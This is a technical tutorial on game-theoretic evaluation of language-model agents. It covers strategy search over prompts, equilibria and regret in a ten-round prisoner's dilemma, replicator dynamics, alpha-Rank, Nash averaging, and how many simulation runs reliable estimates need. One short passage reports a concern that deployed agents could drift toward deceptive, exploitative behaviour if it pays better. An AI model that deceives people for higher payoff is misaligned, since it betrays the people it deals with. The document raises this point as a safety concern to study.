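In the negotiation game, σ is Plain for both firms, so the search would test candidates against Plain. If a candidate earned more than Plain does, the analyst would add it and then run it against itself and against Persuader to complete the table.

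If the game has finitely many strategies and step 3 always finds an exact best response, double oracle ends at an equilibrium of the full game, though it may have to add every strategy first. Because nobody can search all possible prompts, the best reply found gives only a lower bound on regret, and a stronger search might raise it. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a profile that a search with given resources has failed to improve on.

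*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) applied PSRO to agents that traded fruit by message. Each strategy was a prompt instruction about tone. The initial tones were "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", and the first equilibrium gave the most weight to "submissive". In each round, the program sampled new tones, tried each against the current equilibrium and added the one with the highest payoff. It added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". A language model (PaLM 2) assigned the payoffs, so the choice of tones depended on that model's scoring.

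The prompt with the highest of many noisy average payoffs also tends to have benefited from luck. New runs alone give a fairer estimate of its payoff.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each new strategy as a program. Its prompt contained the rules of the game and either the opponents' code or a summary of how they played. In the simplest version, the model wrote one program per round of PSRO. In another, it received the program's score and could revise a losing program up to ten times. The most elaborate version used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model repeatedly modifies the higher-scoring programs.

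The final strategies played rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs written by people. When Gemini wrote each program in one attempt and saw descriptions of the opponents, the final strategy won by an average of 130 points and lost by 67 to its toughest opponent. When Gemini saw nothing about the opponents, the average was similar, at 135 points, but the worst loss was 614. A strategy with a good average can therefore still have a weakness that another player could exploit.

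In a simplified form of poker, better search also reduced the worst loss against three test opponents, from 19.6 with single attempts to 9.8 with revisions and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve. The finished programs don't call a language model during play, but the same kind of search could write the code f that surrounds one.

A strategy designed to beat the equilibrium of a short list of strategies may beat those opponents and few others. Hennes and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiments. The equilibrium often put most of its weight on the newest program, so a prompt that left out low-weight opponents might show only that program. Prompts that included the five opponents with the most weight generally worked better. Other versions of PSRO change the target that new strategies are designed to beat, for example by mixing the equilibrium with a uniform distribution over all the strategies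 found so far.

One of these versions can look better than another even when both have found the same strategies. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang, Ma and Wellman, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, in which two methods start from the same strategy and add the same second one. One method replies to the equilibrium of its list, and the other to an even mixture. In the full game, a player could gain 2 by switching away from the equilibrium but only 1.5 by switching away from the even mixture, so the second method seems to be ahead.

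One recommendation is to judge the whole list of strategies by the lowest regret that any mixture of them can achieve in the full game, which is about 1.22 per player in this example. Computing this requires best responses in the full game, which nobody can find exactly when the strategies are prompts. A common substitute is to pool the strategies found by all the methods and calculate regret using only switches to strategies in that pool.

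## Equilibria, regret and population change from an estimated table

An analyst with a finished payoff table can summarise it in several ways. The summaries sometimes disagree, because each answers a different question:

| Summary | Question it answers | What it needs besides the table |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Which profiles give no player a reason to switch? | Nothing |
| Regret | How much could a player gain by switching away from a given profile? | The profile |
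| Replicator dynamics | Which variants spread if players copy those who earn more? | The starting shares |
| α-Rank | Where does a population spend its time if newcomers keep appearing? | Population size and strength of selection |
| Nash averaging | Which mixture of variants does no opponent beat on average? | A measure of who beat whom |

The calculations below treat the payoffs as exact, although real estimates contain sampling noise and the referee's errors.

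### Three variants in a ten-round game

In each round of this prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate earn 3 each, and two who both defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. There are three agent variants. The first always cooperates. The second plays tit for tat, which means that it cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. The third always defects. Over ten rounds, the variant in each row earns:

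| Own variant | Against always cooperate | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Against a defector, tit for tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector earns 5 + 9 = 14.

If both players use tit for tat, each earns 30. A player who switched would still earn 30 with always cooperate and would earn 14 with always defect, so the regret is zero and the profile is an equilibrium. If both always defect, each earns 10 and would earn 9 by switching to tit for tat or 0 by switching to always cooperate, so this profile is also an equilibrium. If both always cooperate, each earns 30 but could earn 50 by switching to always defect, so the regret is 20 and the profile is not an equilibrium.

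To find mixed equilibria, the analyst picks the variants that will have a positive share, solves for the shares that make their payoffs equal, and checks that no other variant would earn more. Take tit for tat with share t and always defect with share 1 − t:

- Tit for tat earns 30t + 9(1 − t) = 9 + 21t.
- Always defect earns 14t + 10(1 − t) = 10 + 4t.

The two variants earn the same payoff, about 10.2, when t = 1/17. Always cooperate would earn only 1.8 against this mixture, so the mixture is also an equilibrium.

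Tit for tat and always cooperate earn 30 in any mixture of the two. If c is the share of unconditional cooperators, a defector would earn 14 + 36c. This is no more than 30 when c is at most 4/9, so every mixture within that limit is an equilibrium. No other combination of variants adds an equilibrium, because tit for tat earns more than always cooperate whenever there are any defectors, and always defect earns more than always cooperate when only those two are present.

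Even this small table has infinitely many equilibria, with payoffs from 10 to 30 per player, and the definition of equilibrium gives no way to choose among them. Finding equilibria also gets harder as the table grows, because the number of combinations of variants to check rises from 7 with three variants to 1,023 with ten. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) point out in *α-Rank* that finding an equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, although it is easy in two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

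### Regret against agents outside the table

Let X be the set of variants in the table and S the set of all possible agents. For a symmetric profile in which everyone plays σ,

max over s′ in S of u(s′, σ) − u(σ, σ) ≥ max over s′ in X of u(s′, σ) − u(σ, σ)

because adding strategies can never lower the maximum. The right-hand side is the regret an analyst can compute from the table, so it is only a lower bound on the regret against all possible agents. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, call a profile "confirmed" once they have evaluated every switch within the table, but such a profile can still have a high regret against agents that nobody listed.

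In the ten-round game, a fourth variant could play tit for tat for nine rounds and then defect in the tenth. Against tit for tat it would earn 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, the most any agent can earn, so the true regret of everyone playing tit for tat is exactly 2. If everyone adopted this new variant, each would earn 28, and a player who defected in the last two rounds would earn 30. Each further reply defects one round earlier, until the players always defect.

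No agent can earn more than 10 against always defect, because cooperating with a defector earns 0 instead of 1. Both profiles have zero regret in the original table, but only the always-defect profile would keep zero regret no matter which agents were added.

The argument against tit for tat depends on players knowing which round is last. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) analyse the same three strategies in a game that continues after each round with a fixed probability. Tit for tat remains an equilibrium if that probability is high enough. An analyst should therefore check whether the agents' prompt gives the number of rounds and, if so, include a variant that defects near the end.

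In most simulations in ordinary language, the best reply is too complicated to calculate, but the range of the payoffs still gives an upper bound on regret. If a referee gives scores from 0 to 10 and every player in a profile averages 7, no player can gain more than 3 by changing strategy. The true regret lies between the largest gain found by experiment and this bound.

### Which variants spread

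The replicator equation describes how the shares of variants in a large population change when success breeds imitation:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ [ fᵢ(x) − f̄(x) ]

Here xᵢ is the share of variant i, ẋᵢ is its rate of change, fᵢ(x) is the variant's average payoff against the current population, and f̄(x) is the average payoff of the whole population. A variant's share grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes a process that the equation approximates. Agents meet in random pairs, and from time to time an agent compares its payoff with another's. If the other agent's payoff is higher, the first agent switches to that agent's strategy at a rate proportional to the difference.

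With only tit for tat and always defect in the population, the equation becomes

ṫ = t(1 − t)(17t − 1)

so tit for tat spreads once its share exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. The threshold is low because tit for tat loses little to defectors and gains a lot from its own kind. Against a defector it earns 1 point less than another defector would (9 instead of 10). Against tit for tat it earns 16 points more than a defector would (30 instead of 14). One meeting with its own kind therefore makes up for 16 meetings with defectors.

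Unconditional cooperators raise the threshold because defectors profit from them. In the solution for all three variants, tit for tat drives out the defectors if t > (1 + c)/17, and defectors take over if t is below this value. Defectors take over from about 16% of all possible starting mixtures, which form the basin of attraction for that outcome.

Larger games rarely have such a simple solution, so researchers estimate basins by simulation. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) ran the equation 1,000 times from random starting shares. It used two populations, one for each side of the game, as a game between buyers and sellers would also require. Wellman and colleagues mention a research group that searched for new trading strategies and measured a strategy's success by the size of its basin.

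When all variants start with equal shares, the result depends on how many near-copies are on the list. With one copy of each variant, tit for tat starts at 33% and the defectors disappear. With 15 slightly different prompts that all produce constant defection, tit for tat starts at 1/17 (about 5.9%), just below the threshold of about 6.2%, and defection takes over. Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, so this can easily happen by accident.

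### How defectors come back

Once the defectors are gone, tit for tat and always cooperate both earn 30, and the equation leaves their shares unchanged. In a finite population, the shares drift by chance. Mistakes can also favour unconditional cooperators, as *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident in round one, they take turns defecting for the rest of the game and earn 25 each instead of 30. Unconditional cooperators don't retaliate, so an accidental defection doesn't lead to more defections.

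When unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population, a newly arrived defector earns more than 30 and begins to spread. Whether defectors take over permanently depends on how much tit for tat is left. If a few defectors enter a population of 80% always cooperate and 20% tit for tat, then under the replicator equation they rise to about 79% of the population, run out of cooperators to exploit, and lose to tit for tat. If always cooperate starts above 8/9, the defectors take over permanently. In a small population, the last tit-for-tat players could also die out by chance while the defectors are rising.

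Always defect is harder to displace. It is an evolutionarily stable strategy because, when almost everyone plays it, it earns more than any other strategy in the table. Tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable, because always cooperate does equally well in a population that plays tit for tat.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that finite populations with three strategies cycle from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, then back to always-defect. An analyst who left always-cooperate out of the table because no sensible firm would deploy it would miss how defectors return.

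García and Traulsen object more broadly to hand-picked lists. When they included every strategy that responds only to the other player's last move, the population cooperated somewhat less than it did with the usual three strategies. They recommend listing all strategies of similar complexity and letting the dynamics determine which ones matter. An analyst can't list every prompt of a given length, but can include simple relatives of each successful variant, such as one that is more trusting and one that never retaliates.

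The replicator equation can't bring back a variant whose share has fallen to zero. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) dealt with this in one of its prisoner's dilemma tournaments by adding a randomly moving agent at the start of each phase, so that the population never settled completely.

### α-Rank

α-Rank makes the arrival of newcomers part of the model. Each player in the game has its own population of m individuals, all using the same variant at first. Occasionally one individual tries a different variant, which either takes over its population or disappears before the next newcomer arrives. If the newcomer's payoff against the other populations exceeds the current variant's by Δ, then it takes over with probability

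ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

or 1/m if Δ is zero. The parameter α determines how strongly payoffs affect imitation. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, where each state assigns one variant to every population. α-Rank orders the states by the fraction of time the process spends in them in the long run.

Omidshafiei and colleagues use m = 50 and α = 0.1 in their introductory examples. With these values, two populations playing the ten-round game spend about 96% of the time both always defecting and 3% both playing tit for tat. Mutual defection lasts longer because it is harder to disrupt. When the other population always defects, a tit-for-tat newcomer earns 1 point less than the current variant and has only a 0.07% chance of taking over. When the other population plays tit for tat, an always-cooperate newcomer earns the same as the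 current variant and has a 2% chance of taking over, after which the other population can profit by defecting.

Removing always cooperate from the table reverses the result. A defector arriving among tit-for-tat players earns 14 instead of 30 and almost never takes over, so the process spends nearly all its time with both populations playing tit for tat. Including always cooperate therefore changes which variant ranks first, even though the process spends less than 1% of its time in states that contain it.

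Omidshafiei and colleagues also give a simpler version for symmetric two-player games with a single population. It compares only what two variants earn against each other. For tit-for-tat and always-defect, those payoffs are 9 and 14, so defectors take over whether or not always-cooperate is in the table. This version leaves out the 30 points that tit-for-tat players earn among themselves. In games where players can gain by cooperating, an analyst should therefore say which version produced a ranking.

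The units of payoff also matter in α-Rank. Because α multiplies Δ, doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling α. In the replicator equation, doubling the payoffs only makes the population follow the same path twice as fast. Wellman and colleagues describe the usual remedy for α-Rank, which is to repeat the calculation with different values of α until the ranking stops changing.

### Nash averaging

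*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging for contests with winners and losers. The method starts with the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that each agent beats each other agent. Two imaginary players then each choose a mixture of agents, and each player's payoff is the average log-odds that an agent drawn from their mixture beats one drawn from the other player's. In equilibrium, no mixture has a positive average payoff against the one the other player has chosen. If several equilibria exist, the method picks the one that spreads its weight most evenly across agents. Each agent's score is its average log-odds against that mixture.

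The main advantage of Nash averaging is that copies of an agent don't distort the scores. In one example, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A plain average gives all three the same score. Adding a second copy of C makes B look best, because B now has two opponents it can beat. Elo ratings, which come from chess, have the same weakness. Nash averaging splits C's weight between the two copies and still gives every agent the same score.

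However, the weights can change abruptly. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results moves the weights from an even split between two agents to 100% on one.

To apply Nash averaging to the ten-round game, an analyst could replace the log-odds with the difference in points. Always defect outscores tit for tat by 14 to 9 and always cooperate by 50 to 0, so it receives all the weight. Tit for tat gets a score of −5, even though two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much as two defectors. Nash averaging suits chess, where the only aim is to beat the opponent, but in a negotiation both sides may care more about how much they earn than about who earns more.

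Using the players' own payoffs instead of the difference would avoid this, but the protection against copies can then fail. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows this with Chicken, a game in which each driver either swerves or goes straight. In the most evenly spread equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. Adding a second copy of "straight" to the table makes this equilibrium the least evenly spread, so the rule selects a different one.

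### Who are the players?

Equilibrium analysis assumes that someone switches strategies when doing so would raise their payoff. Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) state that Concordia agents "do not make decisions by optimizing". The agents have no utility function, and the program chooses their actions by prompting the language model to answer what a person like this one does in a situation like this. Prompting can make an agent appear to pursue a goal, and a designer could add a component that maximises reward, but neither is part of the basic design. On this view, a profile's regret gives no reason to expect its agents to change what they do.

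Vezhnevets and colleagues also object that game theory requires the modeller to know in advance how individual choices combine into payoffs, but estimating the payoffs by simulation largely removes this requirement.

The first objection is correct if the players are the agents themselves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), an evolutionary model predicted more defection as the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma grew, but the five language models taken together became more cooperative. The paper doesn't treat this as a refutation of the evolutionary model, because that model describes selection among strategies and the language models were not undergoing selection.

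Analysts usually treat whoever chooses the agent as the player in a meta-game. A firm can compare two negotiating agents and deploy the one that earns more. An equilibrium then means that no firm could gain by changing its choice while the others kept theirs. This assumes that firms care about the payoff in the table and can find out what it is. A firm that chooses its agent by price or brand may never switch, however large the regret.

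Selection can also happen without anyone comparing all the options. If users copy whichever agent seems to be working for others, the replicator equation may describe how the mixture of agents changes. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that this matters for safety because deployed agents could drift towards exploitation, whatever their developers first intended, if deceptive agents keep earning more than cooperative ones. To predict such a drift, an analyst needs each agent's current share and some evidence about how people choose agents, neither of which is in a payoff table.

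Both replies assume that many people choose separately, but a single company may guide a large share of them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game among providers of advice. Each provider instructs a fixed share of the population and tries to maximise its clients' total payoff. Clients follow the instructions and meet at random. The paper's example is online advertising, where a single bidding platform may act for several advertisers competing for the same slot.

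If every provider advises only one side of the interaction, such as buyers, the equilibria are the same as when individuals choose for themselves. New equilibria can appear when a provider advises both sides, because its clients then meet each other. Shaki and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which players get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients on each side and another advises the other 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. The small provider's clients average −0.4, because they mostly meet cooperators.

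Being larger doesn't always make a provider worse for its clients. In a game that rewards players for choosing the same action as the majority, clients of the larger provider do better. In another of the paper's examples, the provider of intermediate size does best.

The same change of players can remove an equilibrium of the ten-round game. Universal defection is an equilibrium among individuals, since one who switches to tit for tat loses a point. But if a provider that advises 10% of the population on both sides switched all its clients at once, they would average 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1, up from 10. Any provider with more than 1/21 of the population would gain from this switch, so universal defection is not an equilibrium among providers of that size.

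Many more outcomes become possible if the providers' game repeats indefinitely. Shaki and colleagues prove that sufficiently patient providers can approximately sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Providers see only what clients did, not who advised them, so the proof has to show how they can work out which of them deviated. Cooperation is one possible outcome, but the theorem doesn't show that providers will reach it.

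Shaki and colleagues describe their work as looking ahead rather than making a claim about current systems. Real users can ignore advice or change providers, and a provider may care more about keeping its customers than about those customers' average payoff. An analyst who treats providers as the players therefore needs evidence about their aims and market shares, as well as a table of how their agents perform.

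## How many runs the estimates need

The calculations for the ten-round game left out sampling error, but even a small error can create or remove an equilibrium. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* points out that α-Rank and Nash averaging also assume a table without noise, which analysts seldom have. The number of runs needed depends on how large an error would change the conclusion.

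### From payoff error to regret

Let u be the true payoffs in the refereed game and û their estimates. Suppose every estimate in the table is within e of the true payoff. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of table entries, so its error is also at most e.

Now let σ be an equilibrium of the estimated table, and let s be any strategy in the table that player i could switch to. Then

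uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) + e ≤ ûᵢ(σ) + e ≤ uᵢ(σ) + 2e

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no switch is profitable in the estimated table. Player i therefore gains at most 2e by switching, so the true regret of σ is at most 2e. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved this bound in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*.

The bound can't be any tighter. Suppose Plain truly earns 0.60 against Plain and Persuader earns 0.65, but both are estimated at 0.625, so each estimate is off by 0.025. Both firms playing Plain would then look like an equilibrium, but its true regret would be 0.05, twice the error in each estimate.

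By the same reasoning, every true equilibrium has an estimated regret of at most 2e, as Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. An analyst who lists all profiles with an estimated regret up to 2e will therefore include every true equilibrium and no profile with a true regret above 4e.

These results bound the regret of σ, but they don't guarantee that σ is close to a true equilibrium. In the three-bidder auction, everyone bidding 0.5 has a regret of only 0.1, so a slightly different set of runs could make it a second equilibrium, far from the first.

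### Runs for Plain and Persuader

In the negotiation table, Plain earns more than Persuader, by 0.05 when the opponent is Plain and by 0.10 when the opponent is Persuader. The smaller gap determines the precision needed. If every entry is off by less than 0.025, each estimated gap is off by less than 0.05, so neither can have the wrong sign.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error without assuming anything about payoffs except their range. For an average of m independent runs with payoffs between 0 and 1,

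P(|û − u| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2me²)

With K entries in the table, the chance that at least one is off by e or more is at most K times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2K/δ) / (2e²)

For four entries, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and e = 0.025, m is ln(160)/0.00125, or about 4,060 runs per entry. Each run of Plain against Persuader contributes to two entries, so the table needs three sets of runs, or about 12,180 runs in total.

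This calculation adds up the chances of error, which is valid even when payoffs depend on each other. Tuyls and colleagues multiplied probabilities instead, which requires independent payoffs. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues call that assumption needlessly strong. It would usually be false here, because two negotiators' payoffs come from the same conversation.

An ordinary comparison of two averages needs far fewer runs. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.2 from run to run, the standard error of the difference between two averages of m runs each is 0.2 × √(2/m). Two standard errors equal the gap of 0.05 when m = 128, but with 128 runs per entry, the estimated gap would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 251 runs per entry.

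| Method | What it assumes | Runs per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, all four entries | Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 | 4,060 |
| Bennett, all four entries | Also, the standard deviation is at most 0.2 | 785 |
| One comparison, 80% chance of detecting the gap | Averages are roughly normal, standard deviation 0.2 | 251 |
| One comparison, gap equal to two standard errors | The same | 128 |

Hoeffding's figure is about 32 times the last one, a ratio made up of three factors. Payoffs between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5, and allowing for 0.5 instead of 0.2 multiplies the number of runs by 6.25. Requiring each entry to be accurate, rather than just the difference between two, doubles the number. The remaining factor of about 2.5 arises because the figure covers all four entries at once and because the inequality overestimates the probability of large errors.

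Bennett's inequality, in the form that Wellman and colleagues give, accounts for the variance and removes much of the first factor. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) uses bounds of this kind to get the same guarantees as earlier work with far fewer samples.

The worst-case bound suits an analyst who has no data yet or needs a guarantee that covers every equilibrium of the table. Once a pilot has given a reasonable estimate of the standard deviation, the ordinary comparison is enough for a single question chosen in advance, such as whether Persuader beats Plain against Plain. It isn't enough for searching a large table for any profitable switch, because some switches will look profitable by chance.

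For larger tables, the worst-case bound often requires too many runs to be practical. Six players and five variants give 210 profiles and 630 separate payoffs. The runs per profile only double, to about 8,100, because K is inside a logarithm, but the total is 1.7 million runs. With 20 runs per profile, e would be 0.50, and the bound would guarantee only that regret is at most 1, which is true of any profile on this scale.

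Tuyls and colleagues had the same problem. For three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, they had 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings. With e = 0.15, they could be at least 78% confident that the estimated equilibrium had a true regret of at most 0.30, where a certain win is worth 1. In a small poker game with payoffs from −13 to 13, they had 100 samples per profile but would have needed 886,000 for 95% confidence with e = 0.05. The number is so large because it grows with the square of the ratio of the payoff range to e.

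Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs. In the contribution game of Huynh and colleagues, replacing one of six agents cut the success rate from 100% to about 37% (11 of 30 runs). The standard error of the lower rate is about 9 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

### Why identical runs differ

Payoffs vary between runs of the same profile because the agents choose different words, the game master writes different events, and a model acting as referee may score the same transcript differently. The situation, the characters' backstories, and the role each variant plays may also change from run to run.

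Setting the agents' temperature to zero doesn't make them deterministic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on 500 programming tasks, with two sets of surrounding code and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the differences persisted at temperature zero. Even at that setting, rounding and the way servers batch requests can change a word. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, but then one agent searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

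Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows their advice to plan the number of runs this way. But each of these runs covers all 500 tasks, so 9 runs are 4,500 attempts. Simulating each profile nine times would give much less precise estimates.

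An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which one agent's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although the software started in the same state each time. The paper presents this as a striking case, so it doesn't show how much scores typically vary.

An analyst can measure how much noise the referee adds by scoring the same transcripts several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this for agents that use software tools and work with images. Repeated scoring gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models' success rates, and repeating the whole test gave 1.21 and 0.70. The paper concludes that both kinds of noise are small and don't change the ranking. But each standard deviation comes from only three repeats, so if the noise is normally distributed, the 95% interval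 runs from about half the estimate to six times it. The estimates are too imprecise to establish which source of noise is larger.

The game master's effect is harder to isolate because a different event in one turn changes what the agents do in the next. An analyst can hold the state and the attempted action fixed and generate the event many times, but this measures the variation in only one turn. To find how that variation affects payoffs, the analyst has to continue the simulation several times from each event.

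Because there are only a few roles, the number of runs a variant plays in each can be fixed in advance instead of left to chance. For the variant that earned 0.7 as a boss and 0.3 as a worker, assigning roles at random over 100 runs adds a standard error of 0.02 to its average, because the number of times it is the boss varies. Giving it exactly 50 runs in each role removes this error without adding runs.

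### Many runs of one scenario

A scenario is the situation the agents face, including the goods for sale and the other characters. If an analyst runs Persuader 128 times in one apple market, the average measures precisely how well it does in that market. The average measures how well it does in markets in general much less reliably, because anything unusual about this market affects all 128 runs the same way.

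With J randomly chosen scenarios and T runs in each, the variance of the average payoff is

Var = σ_b²/J + σ_w²/(JT)

where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term. Suppose that the total variance of 0.04 in the negotiation example consists of 0.01 between scenarios and 0.03 within them:

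| Design | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario, 128 runs | 0.101 | 4 |
| 8 scenarios, 16 runs each | 0.039 | 27 |
| 128 scenarios, 1 run each | 0.018 | 128 |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to test questions and shows that, for a fixed number of runs, using as many different questions as possible minimises the variance of the estimate. If the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

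They also measured the share of variance that lies between questions, known as the intraclass correlation. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. The paper also gives a simpler standard error that treats all trials as independent, but this would understate the uncertainty about new questions, most severely when the correlation is high.

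Some repeats are still useful because σ_b² and σ_w² can't be separated without them. Two runs in each of many scenarios are enough for a rough estimate. If the conclusion concerns only one scenario, repeating that scenario is the right design.

To compare variants, the analyst should run them in the same scenarios. A market with generous customers may raise everyone's payoff, but subtracting one variant's payoff from another's removes this shared advantage. If all of the 0.01 variance between scenarios were shared, the two-standard-error comparison would need 96 scenarios instead of 128, with each profile run once per scenario. Subtraction doesn't remove an advantage that only Persuader gets from certain markets, so the analyst still needs many scenarios.

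Areyan Viqueria and colleagues provide a formal basis for this design. In their model, the simulator draws a random condition and then evaluates the profiles under it. Their example is weather, with all payoffs high on snowy days and low on rainy ones. The guarantee holds as long as the conditions are drawn independently.

Analysts can also adjust payoffs for luck they can measure, a technique called control variates. Wellman and colleagues describe a supply-chain simulation in which each run took seven hours of processor time and customer demand varied greatly. Adjusting for the demand in each run cut the amount of simulation needed by up to 50%. In a fruit market, the same adjustment could use the value of the stock each merchant happened to receive.

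### Confidence intervals for regret

The usual formula for a confidence interval doesn't work for regret, because regret is a maximum and the central limit theorem applies to averages. *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* (Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, 2014) recommends the bootstrap, which uses the spread of the data to estimate how much the result could have differed. For each profile, the bootstrap randomly draws the same number of runs from the existing ones, with replacement, keeping the payoffs from each run together. It then recalculates the payoff table and the regret of the profile being tested. After many repetitions, the 95th percentile of these regrets serves as an upper confidence bound.

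Wellman and colleagues try this on a two-bidder auction with 20 samples per profile. Bennett's inequality gave an e of about 5.63, which guarantees only that regret is below 11.3. The bootstrap's 95th percentile for regret was 0.72, and the true regret was 0.01.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial games with known payoffs. In one set of very noisy games with payoffs from 0 to 100, the true regret of mixed equilibria was below the 95% bound 95.1% of the time with 10 samples per profile and 95.5% with 100. For pure equilibria, the figures were 92.4% and 94.7%. The bound on pure equilibria was 34.4 points with 10 samples, so an equilibrium reported from that few samples could have been a very poor one. With 100 samples, the bound was 1.5 points.

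Areyan Viqueria and colleagues warn that the bootstrap can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. Suppose an agent's negotiations collapse in 5% of runs. A sample of 20 runs has a 36% chance of containing no collapse, and resampling it can't produce one.

If the conclusion is meant to cover scenarios in general, the bootstrap should resample whole scenarios:

1. Run every relevant profile in every scenario.
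2. Draw scenarios at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
3. For each scenario drawn, include all its runs of all profiles. If a scenario comes up twice, include them twice.
4. Recalculate the table and the regret, then repeat from step 2.

Resampling individual runs rather than whole scenarios would treat 16 runs of one market as 16 different markets and make the confidence interval too narrow. With only a handful of scenarios, even resampling whole scenarios is unreliable, and adding more runs of the same scenarios won't fix that.

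Noise also biases estimates of regret upward. If five variants all earn the same against a given opponent, the true regret of using any of them is zero. But with 20 runs each and a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, one of the averages will probably be higher than the current variant's by luck, and the estimated regret averages about 0.05. It averages 0.10 with 50 equally good variants, and 0.02 with five variants and 128 runs each. Adding variants without increasing the number of runs per variant can therefore make a stable profile look unstable.

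Estimated regret is biased downward if the analyst chose the profile because it looked stable in the same data. For example, an equilibrium of the estimated table has an estimated regret of zero, whatever its true regret. Fresh runs of the profile and its possible switches remove this bias, but the largest estimated gain among the switches is still too high on average. To avoid that too, the analyst can pick the best-looking switch with half of the fresh runs and estimate its gain with the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of that switch's gain, though a different switch might gain more.

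### Choosing which profiles to run again

Giving every profile the same number of runs is wasteful because a few samples are enough to rule some of them out, as Jordan and colleagues note. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues introduced progressive sampling with pruning, a procedure that rules profiles out with a guarantee. It collects a batch of runs, calculates e, and drops every profile with an estimated regret above 2e, since a true equilibrium cannot have an estimated regret that large. It then collects a larger batch for the remaining profiles. The permitted 5% chance of error has to be divided among the batches. The 2e rule works only for equilibria without mixing. To find mixed equilibria, the procedure can drop only strategies that another strategy clearly dominates. It can also stop sampling a payoff once its error is within the target, which *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in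 Simulation-Based Games* (2022) calls well-estimated pruning.

Wiedenbeck and colleagues instead use the bootstrap to decide when to stop. Their method adds runs until some equilibrium of the estimated table has an upper confidence bound below a chosen regret. They compared it with two common rules of thumb in random games with payoffs from 0 to 100 and a lot of noise. The target regret was 0.5, and they allowed at most 1,000 runs per profile:

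| Stop when | Average runs per profile | Average true regret |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated equilibria stop changing | 79 | 2.64 |
| Every payoff has a small standard error | 1,000 | 0.52 |
| The bootstrap bound on regret is low enough | 94 | 0.93 |

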